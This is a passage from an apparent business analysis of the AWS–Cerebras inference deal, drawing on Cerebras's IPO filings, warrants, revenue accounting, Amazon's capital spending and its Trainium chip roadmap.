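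AWS still has the advantage of its existing customers. Burke cites a Futurum survey in which 63.9% of enterprises deploy AI through managed cloud services such as Bedrock, and many of them would rather choose a faster option there than sign up with another supplier. AWS may also be able to charge less if Trainium makes prefill cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs do, but it has not published the service's price or cost. However, Nvidia and Cerebras plan to use Vera Rubin racks with CS-4 and CS-5 systems in 2027, the same year AWS expects to launch a design it announced with the older CS-3.

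## What Cerebras's filings show about the value of the deal

AWS and Cerebras did not disclose the size of their deal in March 2026. Cerebras went public two months later, and US law required it to describe its important contracts and risks. Its final prospectus, dated 13 May, sets out the main legal terms of the AWS deal but gives no dollar value. The prospectus and the company's later results allow a rough estimate of how much AWS matters to Cerebras.

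### The term sheet

A term sheet is a short summary of a deal that two companies sign before their lawyers write the full contract. Many are largely non-binding, but the one Cerebras signed with AWS in March is binding on pricing, exclusivity, minimum capacity and some other protections for AWS. It also includes a binding initial lease of several years.

AWS will therefore make recurring payments to rent the first CS-3s. Under an ordinary lease, Cerebras would still own them. The prospectus doesn't specify who will run the machines from day to day. Cerebras operates clusters for some other customers, but Amazon's promise of the usual AWS security and isolation suggests that AWS will control these machines.

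The lease depends on Cerebras reaching technical milestones that it doesn't list. If they include a working split system, the delay to 2027 has probably pushed back some of the income.

Beyond the initial lease, the known commitments bind only Cerebras. The "minimum capacity" is an amount Cerebras has promised to supply, not an amount AWS must buy, since Cerebras later refers to "our minimum capacity commitments to AWS". AWS has options to add systems and to buy hardware outright, but Cerebras discloses no obligation for AWS to use them.

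The exclusivity clause partly clarifies the word "exclusively" in the March press release, because it confirms that a binding restriction protects AWS. The restriction's scope is still unknown, but it evidently allowed the later deals with Microsoft and Oracle.

In May the two companies still had to negotiate the full contracts, called definitive agreements, and Cerebras warned investors that the talks could fail. In June Cerebras (2026) listed the start of the partnership among its first-quarter highlights, and in August it said the partnership had deepened. Cerebras did not mention a signed definitive agreement in either set of results, though the companies may have signed one without announcing it.

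### Amazon's warrant

Cerebras committed to issue AWS a warrant, which is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price. The warrant covers up to 2,696,678 non-voting shares at $100 each and lasts seven years. At the $185 price of the public share sale, the full warrant would have been worth $85 a share, or about $229 million, if AWS could have used it immediately. The shares it covers equal about 1.3% of those outstanding after the sale.

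AWS can't exercise the warrant immediately, because it vests in stages. Vesting depends partly on AWS buying products "in volumes substantially beyond the initial lease", so at least part of the warrant rewards AWS for buying much more than it has committed to. Vesting also depends on other triggers that Cerebras doesn't name. In the notes to its accounts, Cerebras says some conditions are based on time.

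Cerebras has also given warrants to OpenAI and to G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, on much more generous terms.

| Holder | Maximum shares | Price per share | What the holder must do | Value at $185 per share, after paying the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33,445,026 | $0.00001 | mainly take delivery of computing capacity, up to 2,000 MW | $6.2 billion |
| G42 (two warrants) | 3,513,491 | $0.01 | nothing further; G42 has already used both | $650 million |
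| AWS | 2,696,678 | $100 | buy well beyond the initial lease, among other conditions | $229 million |

The $100 price gave AWS no immediate profit. In the same month, Cerebras sold a small number of the same class of shares to a data-center landlord for $89.02 each. AWS would gain only if the shares rose, and they did rise.

Cerebras offered 27 times as much stock for OpenAI's business as for Amazon's. The most obvious explanation is that it expected far smaller orders from AWS, although the filings can't confirm this because the term sheet's prices are secret and AWS may have bargained for low prices instead of shares.

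### How warrants reduce reported revenue

When a company gives shares to a customer in connection with a sale, accountants treat the value of the shares as a discount. The customer still pays the full invoice in cash, but the company reports less revenue.

For example, Cerebras valued G42's first warrant in December 2025 at $82.02 per share, or $152.4 million for 1,857,516 shares. It recorded that amount as an asset and will deduct it from revenue in proportion to the related sales, over a period that could last until October 2031. If those sales were spread evenly over the period, the deduction would be about $26 million a year.

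The deductions began in 2026 and cover all customer warrants together. The table combines the results that Cerebras published in June and August with its third-quarter results of 12 November.

| Quarter of 2026 | Reported revenue | Deduction for warrants | Revenue before the deduction | Deduction as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $193.4 million | $2.1 million | $195.5 million | 1% |
| Second | $180.1 million | $44.3 million | $224.4 million | 20% |
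| Third | $210.8 million | $36.4 million | $247.2 million | 15% |

Reported revenue fell by 7% in the second quarter, but it would have risen by 15% without the warrants, which reduced it by $44.3 million. Hardware sales accounted for $28 million of that reduction, which left hardware with a gross profit of less than $1 million on reported sales of $54.1 million.

Cerebras also publishes "core" revenue, which excludes the effect of the warrants and the data-center costs it passes on to customers. Cerebras argues that the deductions for the warrants are non-cash and don't reflect its pricing or sales volume. Investors need both figures. Core revenue is the better guide to how much computing customers are buying, but it doesn't show the cost of the shares. Issuing them leaves existing shareholders owning less of the company, and a customer that receives valuable shares along with its machines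 has in effect paid less for the machines.

Amazon's warrant probably accounts for little or none of the deductions up to June. At the end of March, Cerebras had $516.1 million of customer warrants on its balance sheet. That equals G42's first warrant ($152.4 million) plus the first batch of OpenAI's (4,459,337 shares at $82.02, or $365.8 million), minus the $2.1 million already deducted.

By the end of June the total was $1,128.4 million. Cerebras had recorded another $656.6 million of warrants during the quarter, before that quarter's deduction. OpenAI's second batch would account for $457.2 million of this at the same value per share. G42's second warrant, issued in April, would account for the rest if Cerebras valued it at about $120 per share. That is plausible, since Cerebras sold shares at $89.02 in March and $185 in May. Cerebras gives no breakdown, so other combinations are possible.

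### Dependence on a few customers

Before OpenAI, Cerebras depended on two customers in Abu Dhabi. G42 provided 85% of its revenue in 2024. In 2025 G42 provided 24%, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) provided 62%. Cerebras classes the two as related parties, so shifting from one to the other did little to spread the risk. All other customers brought in about $71 million in 2025, or 14% of the $510 million total.

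The OpenAI contract, signed on 24 December 2025, is much larger. OpenAI agreed to buy 750 MW of computing capacity, which Cerebras will deliver in batches from 2026 to 2028. Cerebras values the deal at more than $20 billion, or about 39 times its 2025 revenue. Each batch runs for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it to five. OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1,250 MW by the end of 2030, and its warrant vests in full only if it buys all of that extra capacity.

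OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest in January 2026 to help it build all this. Cerebras can repay in cash or computing, and OpenAI waives the interest on whatever Cerebras repays in computing. But if Cerebras delivers capacity late or the service fails too often, OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract, and Cerebras might then have to repay the loan immediately.

OpenAI is therefore Cerebras's largest future customer and a major lender. If it earned and exercised its whole warrant, it would also own about 13% of the company, based on the number of shares after the public sale. These ties give OpenAI far more influence over Cerebras than AWS has.

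The OpenAI contract could also affect what AWS can sell. It restricts Cerebras from working with certain named competitors of OpenAI or selling them certain products, and Cerebras doesn't disclose the names. If Anthropic is one of those competitors, AWS might be unable to use CS-3s to run the Claude models, which are among the most popular on Bedrock. This is speculation, but it would fit the March announcement, which promised only open models and Nova.

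### How much revenue AWS could bring

The $25.4 billion backlog that Cerebras reported in August included nothing from AWS. Most of it must come from OpenAI. Cerebras's revenue from all customers in the first half of 2026 was $373.5 million, so almost all of OpenAI's $20 billion was still to come. The backlog may be net of OpenAI's warrant, which was worth at most $2.7 billion at the December valuation. Subtracting the warrant and all of the first-half revenue from the $20 billion still leaves OpenAI with about two-thirds of the backlog, or more than three-quarters if the warrant is not subtracted.

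AWS may have made commitments that don't appear in Cerebras's backlog. The initial lease still depended on milestones and further contracts. US accounting rules also treat leases separately from sales contracts, and companies generally leave lease income out of the backlog. But a very large lease would have been worth mentioning to investors, and Cerebras has never disclosed the size of this one.

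The OpenAI contract gives a rough basis for estimating what AWS might pay. At $20 billion for 750 MW, the price is about $27 million per megawatt. That works out to about $8.9 million per megawatt a year if each batch runs for three years, or $6.7 million if it runs for four.

Cerebras expected core revenue of $880 million to $890 million for 2026 and planned to more than triple its revenue in 2027, which implies at least $2.6 billion. To provide a tenth of that revenue, AWS would need to run about 30 to 40 MW of Cerebras machines for all of 2027, or 1,100 to 1,500 CS-3s at 27 kilowatts each.

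AWS could well want that many machines eventually, but it is less likely to have them all when the service launches, which Cerebras expects during the first quarter. A gradual start would put AWS's share of Cerebras's 2027 revenue below 10%. But the estimate assumes that AWS pays what OpenAI pays, and AWS may pay less because it provides the buildings and power.

### The share sale and the results since March

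Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185 in May, raising $5.55 billion before costs. The banks then used an option to buy another 4.5 million shares, which brought the total to $6.4 billion. The price valued the company at about $40 billion.

The timing might suggest that the AWS announcement drove the price up. We can partly check this against the earlier prices in Cerebras's prospectus.

| Date | Event | Price or value per share |
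|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | sale to private investors; offer to buy back employees' shares | $36.23 |
| December 2025 | valuation used for OpenAI's warrant | $82.02 |
| January 2026 | sale to private investors | $89.02 |
| March 2026 | sale to a data-center landlord | $89.02 |
| May 2026 | public share sale | $185.00 |

The value more than doubled between the autumn and the signing of the OpenAI contract, before the AWS deal existed. It doubled again between March and May, after AWS had signed. But the May price also reflected the first OpenAI product on Cerebras machines, released in February, and general demand for AI shares. The landlord's price may also have been out of date, since it matched the January price exactly. These figures therefore don't show how much of the increase came from the AWS announcement.

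Cerebras's accounts since March show a change in its business that has little to do with AWS. Hardware revenue fell from $110.6 million in the first quarter to $54.1 million in the second. Revenue from cloud and other services, which includes the computing it rents out from data centers, rose from $82.8 million to $126 million. Cerebras had predicted this shift in its prospectus and attributed it to its contract with OpenAI, to which it began delivering capacity on 23 January. The quarterly results don't break revenue down by customer, so OpenAI's exact share of the increase is unknown.

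Cerebras lost $450.5 million in the second quarter, compared with $14 million in the first. Most of the loss was a non-cash expense for employees' shares that vested because of the public sale. The company raised its June forecast of $855–865 million for 2026 core revenue. It had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so money was not the immediate obstacle to tripling its revenue.

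### The shortage of data center space

A more likely obstacle is finding data center capacity for the machines. In August Cerebras had just over 600 MW in use or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. OpenAI alone is due 750 MW by the end of 2028, and Cerebras has other cloud customers to serve. Supplying the machines looked easier, because Cerebras had secured the wafers it needed for continued growth and expected its manufacturing capacity to increase more than tenfold during 2026.

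Cerebras doesn't own its data centers. In its prospectus, Cerebras describes a market where demand for space is very high and many developers have little experience. It has had disputes with some providers, and sites have opened late. Its machines also need liquid cooling and a lot of power, so many buildings need lengthy alterations first. Delays can put Cerebras in breach of its promises to customers, including the deadlines in the OpenAI contract.

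The leases are also long. In March 2026 Cerebras signed one for a data center in Canada that will cost about $2.2 billion over ten years, more than four times the company's 2025 revenue. OpenAI commits to each batch of capacity for only three or four years. If OpenAI doesn't renew, Cerebras will have to find another customer for the space or pay for it while it sits empty.

Installing CS-3s in AWS's data centers avoids most of this because AWS provides the building, power and cooling. Cerebras can earn money from a machine without first finding space for it, and if demand falls, AWS is left with the empty space. This may be worth more to Cerebras than the initial rent, because it can build machines faster than it can house them.

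Some limits would remain even with AWS's space. Under a lease, Cerebras pays to build each machine and recovers the money over several years, whereas a hardware sale brings in cash at once. Cerebras had already spent $548.9 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. AWS also has to find room for liquid-cooled machines close to its Trainium servers, and Cerebras had to meet what it called strict standards for performance, scale and reliability before AWS would deploy its machines.

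### Distribution or revenue

The deal's value may lie in distribution and reputation. Approval from a major cloud company may have reassured other buyers and helped bring about the deals with Microsoft and Oracle. In its prospectus, Cerebras gives AWS nearly as much prominence as OpenAI and describes the deal as "providing massive distribution to a broad base of enterprise customers".

Cerebras did not mention a deal with Microsoft or Oracle in its results for the first two quarters, and the Microsoft agreement followed in November. Cerebras's prospectus had listed Microsoft, Oracle and AWS as competitors.

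But other explanations fit just as well. Cerebras was already selling its service through Microsoft's online marketplace by May. Microsoft and Oracle both supply OpenAI with large amounts of computing, so OpenAI's decision to use Cerebras may have influenced them more than Amazon's did. Neither company has credited AWS, and it is unclear whether the Microsoft agreement resembles the AWS deal.

The filings much more directly support the other reading, that AWS has so far brought in little money and Cerebras's business depends mainly on OpenAI. Most of the backlog comes from OpenAI and none from AWS. The size of the AWS lease has not been published, unlike that of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI also has the largest entries among the customer warrants, and Cerebras attributes its shift toward cloud revenue to OpenAI's contract.

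Cerebras nevertheless names AWS among its significant customers in the lists of risks in its June and August results. In the prospectus, Cerebras says AWS may provide a material share of its revenue in the future if AWS's purchases and leases grow in line with the capacity commitments. The warrant gives AWS a reason to increase those purchases and leases.

The filings also support a narrower version of the distribution argument. Cerebras earned 86% of its 2025 revenue from two related customers and then came to rely on a third for most of its backlog, so it has a strong need for many smaller customers. Bedrock could supply them without Cerebras having to sign up each one or find a building for its machines. Microsoft may do the same. US companies must disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of their revenue, so the accounts for 2027 should show whether Amazon or Microsoft has reached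 that share.

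## What Amazon's accounts and chip plans show about its strategy

An order large enough to make AWS one of Cerebras's main customers would hardly show in Amazon's accounts. Amazon entered 2026 planning about $200 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment), according to the headline of Futurum's report on its fourth-quarter 2025 results. The plan has since grown to about $220 billion. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, kept to that figure on 29 October and expected "meaningfully more in 2027".

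That is about $600 million a day. Millward attributes the figure to Amazon in one place and to AWS in another. It most likely covers all of Amazon, so some of the money goes to warehouses and delivery.

Amazon also borrowed $37 billion through a bond sale in March 2026, the month of the Cerebras announcement, according to press reports. That is enough for two months of capital expenditure at this year's rate. Amazon pays for data centers and chips well before customers' fees cover the cost, so its spending can exceed the cash its businesses bring in that year. Long-term bonds let it spread the cost over the years in which the data centers earn money and keep cash in reserve without issuing new shares.

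Jassy told analysts that Amazon had planned its capital expenditure for the next eight to ten quarters, and that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it. If demand weakens, Amazon will still have to repay its debt, and the chips may be out of date before it finishes.

Amazon did not announce the $200 billion spending plan or the bonds as funding for the Cerebras deal. The joint press release doesn't mention either one, and the spending plan came before the deal.

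### The deal in proportion

AWS and Cerebras have not disclosed the price, but Cerebras's revenue from AWS can't exceed its total revenue from all customers. Cerebras expects at most $890 million of core revenue in 2026, or 0.4% of Amazon's capital expenditure. AWS's share must be far smaller, since the service has not started and other customers account for most of Cerebras's sales.

Cerebras's target implies revenue of at least $2.6 billion for 2027. A tenth of that is $260 million, which Amazon spends in about ten hours. This compares only scale, because AWS may record lease payments as running costs, and Cerebras may receive cash before recording it as revenue.

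The hardware comparison gives a similar result. Jassy says AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, which is roughly 6,200 a day. If each draws about one kilowatt, the figure assumed above for Trainium3, AWS adds 40 megawatts of chips in less than a week. The Cerebras machines would need the same amount of power to bring in a tenth of Cerebras's 2027 revenue at OpenAI's prices.

Amazon could have made a much larger commitment. Investors valued Cerebras at about $23 billion in February 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc. Amazon's capital expenditure exceeds that amount in less than six weeks. Nvidia had recently agreed to a deal of similar size with Groq. Cerebras may not have been for sale, and regulators might have objected to a purchase. Even so, an initial lease with options to expand was cautious for a company of Amazon's size.

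### Why AWS wanted another company's chip

In March AWS had no very fast decode chip of its own to sell, and a new chip usually takes years to design and manufacture. Cerebras already had working machines and paying customers.

Customers also seemed willing to pay for speed. Futurum noted in March that Anthropic was charging six times its normal price for about twice the speed and still didn't have enough capacity. A lease let AWS enter that market without first ordering large numbers of an untested chip.

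AWS also needed to improve its reputation in AI. The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* describes AWS as a laggard in AI chips and models. Xie, Ahmad and colleagues rated the chips more highly in December, writing that Amazon had "finally proven itself" with Trainium3. Their judgment supports Trainium as a general-purpose AI chip, but Trainium3 alone still doesn't match Cerebras's speeds.

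### A cheaper tier and a faster one

In March, Nafea Bshara, an AWS vice president who co-founded Annapurna Labs, said AWS would continue to sell inference on Trainium alone to customers who care most about cost, and would add Trainium with Cerebras for those who care most about speed. IEEE ComSoc quotes him as saying, "Our job is to push the speed and lower the price." Andrew Feldman of Cerebras made the same distinction: "If you want slow inference, there will be cheaper ways to go."

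There is a good economic case for the cheaper tier. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) compared the cost of generating tokens on Trainium3 and Nvidia's GB300, using InferenceX, a public benchmark run by their firm, SemiAnalysis. Trainium3 cost the same or less per token once they counted the full cost of owning and running the machines. Amazon doesn't have to pay another chip designer's profit margin on Trainium, so it can keep the saving or pass some of it on to customers.

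Under Bshara's plan, Amazon's chip works on every request in both tiers, though in the faster tier it only reads the prompt. Futurum says Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, would handle jobs such as routing and caching. The network is also Amazon's, so the CS-3 would be the only major part from another company.

The split also reduces the number of CS-3s that AWS needs. Suppose a CS-3 working alone would spend 80% of its time on prefill, and Trainium3 processes ten times as many prompt tokens per joule as a CS-3. By the earlier formulas, one CS-3 with about 11 Trainium3 chips could do the work of five CS-3s. For the same traffic, AWS would rent one machine from Cerebras instead of five and supply the rest of the hardware itself.

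Cerebras may still benefit if the lower cost attracts more users. But with the fivefold gain it advertises, each user needs only a fifth as much of its hardware, so traffic would have to grow fivefold to keep its orders level.

The simpler, aggregated service doesn't use Trainium, and in the split service AWS could bypass Trainium by sending short prompts directly to the CS-3. Amazon earns more from its own chips if the split service becomes the main version, which may help explain why its press release opened with that service, even though it is the harder product.

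### Trainium's customers and AWS's Nvidia purchases

Two of the largest AI developers have committed to Trainium. Anthropic has named AWS its primary training partner. According to IEEE ComSoc, Project Rainier, a system of several hundred thousand Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, was meant to provide more than five times the computing used to train the frontier models of the time. OpenAI will use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Amazon. That is 50 times the 40 megawatts of Cerebras machines considered above.

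OpenAI has also ordered 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, so it is a major customer of both partners. Neither order depends on the Bedrock service. Bedrock was already running customers' requests on Trainium3 when Amazon announced servers with the chip in December 2025.

AWS still buys huge numbers of Nvidia chips. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, said at re:Invent that AWS already had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add two million over the next two years. Haranas reports that he also announced servers with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, which offer two and a half times the inference performance of the GB300 generation.

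One accelerator every 14 seconds comes to about 2.25 million a year. A million Nvidia GPUs a year would be about 44% of that, if AWS counts both in the same way and the pace doesn't change. Nvidia may therefore still provide close to half of Amazon's AI chips, eleven years after Amazon bought Annapurna Labs for an estimated $350–400 million.

Amazon also plans to sell Trainium outside its own cloud. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that sales are due to start in late 2027 and that Jassy called it a multibillion-dollar business. Only AWS can currently offer Trainium paired with Cerebras machines, but other data centers could do so once sales begin, if Amazon's agreement with Cerebras allows it.

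Those plans follow a reorganization in December 2025. Annapurna now belongs to a group under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy, not Garman, and it has its own profit-and-loss account, according to Xie, Ahmad and colleagues. This gives Annapurna a reason to want its own decode chip in AWS data centers. Garman's organization has more freedom to choose whichever chip sells best, although both answer to Jassy.

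### The chips announced at re:Invent 2026

Trainium3SR takes over the role AWS had announced for Cerebras. Haranas reports that one network and one software kit connect its Trainium3 and SRAM chips. This should save AWS much of the work of connecting Trainium to another company's machine.

Ergo reaches its top speed of 2,200 tokens per second on this system in a "Turbo mode", according to EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026). In May, Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second on Cerebras systems for Kimi K2.6, a model of similar total size. Amazon's figure is more than twice as high, but it is a maximum for a model designed together with the chip, and Cerebras has since introduced the faster CS-4. A fair comparison would require running the same model on both companies' machines.

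AWS now has four ways to run a model on Trainium, Cerebras hardware or both, either in use or promised.

| Arrangement | Prefill | Decode | Published speed (tokens per second) | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium alone | Trainium3 | Trainium3 | over 400 for Ergo | in service |
| Trainium3SR | Trainium3 | Amazon's SRAM chip | up to 2,200 for Ergo | limited preview |
| Trainium with Cerebras | Trainium3 | CS-3 | none for this service | expected in the first quarter of 2027 |
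| Cerebras alone | CS-3 | CS-3 | none for this service | promised for 2026, no sign of launch |

AWS also raised its targets for Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027. The chip should have ten times Trainium3's computing speed with 4-bit numbers (up from a target of six times a year earlier), five times its memory bandwidth (up from four), twice its memory and twice its power efficiency. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese account of the conference, adds that AWS will link up to 1,152 of the chips in one system, over connections twice as fast as before. In less than a week, AI agents helping with the design ran hundreds of experiments on power use and made one important training circuit 30% more efficient.

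Trainium4 could make the cheaper tier much faster. With five times Trainium3's memory bandwidth, or 24.5 TB/s, the limit for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would rise from 70 to 350 tokens per second per chip. If memory were the only limit on Ergo, its speed on the same number of chips could rise from 400 to about 2,000 tokens per second. If the connections between chips were the limit, its speed would only double, to about 800. The true figure is probably between the two, and even 800 would be enough for many customers who now need a special fast service.

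But computing speed will grow twice as much as bandwidth. Trainium4's balance point at 4 bits will be about 1,020 operations per byte, compared with 514 for Trainium3, so decode for one user will leave even more of its computing capacity idle. AWS will still have good reason to run decode on a different chip, which could be Cerebras's or its own.

A new network card may also speed up the KV cache transfer. AWS's seventh-generation Nitro card carries 1.6 terabits per second, four times its predecessor's speed. At that rate, sending the 33 GB cache from a 100,000-token prompt would take about 0.16 seconds, instead of 0.66 seconds over a 400-gigabit card. AWS has announced the card for its Vera Rubin servers, but not for the Cerebras service.

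### A lasting supplier or a stopgap?

One reason to think the Cerebras deal is a stopgap is its timing. Trainium3SR reached its first customers nine months after the Cerebras announcement. Given how long chips take to develop, Annapurna was almost certainly working on it when AWS signed the term sheet. AWS would have known that it might soon have its own fast decode chip, and it committed only to an initial lease.

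Cost is another reason for AWS to favor its own chips. Jassy told analysts that owning its chips gives AWS "structural cost advantages". He also said cloud companies' operating margins are about 35 percentage points lower on capacity from neoclouds (firms that mainly rent out GPUs) than on data centers under long leases. That figure doesn't apply directly to the Cerebras machines, which will sit in AWS's own buildings, but AWS still has to pay Cerebras a profit on every machine.

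AWS can replace the CS-3 without customers having to change much, because they call a model on Bedrock and may never learn which chip generated the answer. Trainium does the prefill with or without the CS-3, so AWS could keep those servers and connect them to its own decode chips.

On the other side, capacity is short. If customers take everything AWS installs, AWS can use both Trainium3SR and the CS-3 for several years. A second supplier also protects AWS if its own new chip arrives late or works poorly. AWS's Nvidia orders show that it rarely depends on one supplier, but they are a weaker argument, because many customers rent Nvidia's GPUs by name to run software written for them, while Bedrock hides the hardware.

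Cerebras also leads in software. It has run many open models and several of OpenAI's for paying customers, whereas AWS has published a Trainium3SR speed only for Ergo. Models that Amazon did not design for Trainium3SR may run more slowly on it or need months of work. Cerebras is improving its machines too, with the CS-4 announced and a CS-5 planned. The warrant gives Amazon a reason to buy more from Cerebras, but it is too small to determine Amazon's chip strategy.

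Cerebras is more likely to be a stopgap for Amazon's own models, because Amazon controls both the model and the chip and can adapt them to each other, as it did with Ergo. For other developers' models, Cerebras has an advantage for now. AWS could reasonably use both its own chips and Cerebras's for some years, with Cerebras as the smaller supplier, and rely more on its own as their software catches up.

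AWS's decisions in 2027 will help show whether Cerebras is a stopgap. If AWS buys CS-3s or CS-4s outright, or moves from the CS-3 to the CS-4 soon after launch, it probably plans to keep Cerebras. If it opens Trainium3SR to popular open models while the Cerebras service remains small, Cerebras is probably a stopgap.

### Bedrock as a seller of many models

Jassy said in October that Bedrock could grow as large as EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), AWS's core business of renting out servers. He expects that within two or three years, six to eight models will be able to handle at least 95% of AI workloads, each with different strengths, including response speed, cost, reasoning, coding and visual tasks. Amazon sells access to many models through Bedrock, so it benefits if no single one is best at everything.

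Amazon doesn't publish revenue for Bedrock or the fast-inference service. Bedrock appears to be small compared with AWS as a whole, which Haranas puts at $184 billion, apparently meaning annual revenue. But it is growing quickly, and Jassy called it the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history. The number of tokens Bedrock processed grew nearly 17-fold in a year, and Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold.

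If those companies' use of tokens grew as fast as everyone else's, they paid about 60% less per token than a year earlier. This is a rough estimate, because the two growth rates cover different groups of customers. It fits the falling prices of OpenAI's models, and it suggests why a premium tier would appeal to AWS, which can still charge extra for speed when ordinary tokens get cheaper every few months.

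Fast inference could also increase sales elsewhere in AWS. Jassy describes a cycle in which customers keep their data in AWS, run inference near it, and then buy more computing, storage and networking for their agents. In the earlier example, a coding agent needs an hour to fix a bug, including 18 minutes for tests and other tools. If the agent writes 14 times as fast, the task takes 26.6 minutes. With a steady supply of such tasks, it would then run tests and other tools for about 41 minutes of each hour instead of 18. If the tests run on EC2, AWS would sell more than twice as much computing for them per hour, regardless of which chip runs the model.

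This gives AWS a reason to offer Cerebras's speed even if the Cerebras machines earn little. But the same reason would apply equally to Trainium3SR, and it depends on customers having more work waiting for their agents.

### Which models could run on Cerebras hardware

In March, AWS named only leading open models and Nova for the service. Any model in the split service needs software for both machines and enough users to keep its wafers busy. If the model's weights are private, its developer also has to give permission.

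| Model | On Bedrock | Runs on Cerebras machines elsewhere | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | yes | yes | joining Trainium to the CS-3 |
| Nova | yes | no published result | adapting the models to the wafer |
| Ergo | yes | no published result | competition from Trainium3SR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | yes | OpenAI's agreement |
| Claude | yes | no published result | Anthropic's agreement, and possibly Cerebras's contract with OpenAI |

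GPT-OSS-120B is the easiest candidate because Cerebras already runs it as a split service with AMD chips. It would make a safe first product, but it is too old and too small to attract many customers who pay extra for the best coding agents.

Amazon owns Nova, so it needs nobody's permission to use it. It is less clear how much faster Nova would be. In March, Futurum listed independent tests of Nova among the things to watch for, and no results have appeared.

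Ergo would suit the wafers fairly well. According to Xie, Ahmad and colleagues, three of every four layers attend only to a limited stretch of recent text, so only the remaining quarter need a cache that keeps growing. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 550 GB, which requires 13 wafers, not counting space for users' caches. Because the weights are public, Cerebras could offer Ergo in its own cloud if the license permits. AWS has less reason to run Ergo on a CS-3 because it designed the model for a competing chip.

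The size of the business depends most on the closed models. Futurum asked in March how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI would join the premium tier, and neither has announced that it will. OpenAI would face fewer technical problems because it already uses Cerebras machines for Sol. But it sells that fast version itself and has little capacity to spare, so it may prefer to keep those customers. Anthropic has closer ties to Trainium, and Trainium3SR would let AWS offer a faster Claude without Cerebras.

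If most of Jassy's six to eight leading models turn out to be closed, a Cerebras service limited to open models and Nova would miss most of the demand on Bedrock. Strong open models would help Cerebras more than anything AWS can do with its hardware, because AWS could add them to the service without negotiating with a rival seller of fast inference.
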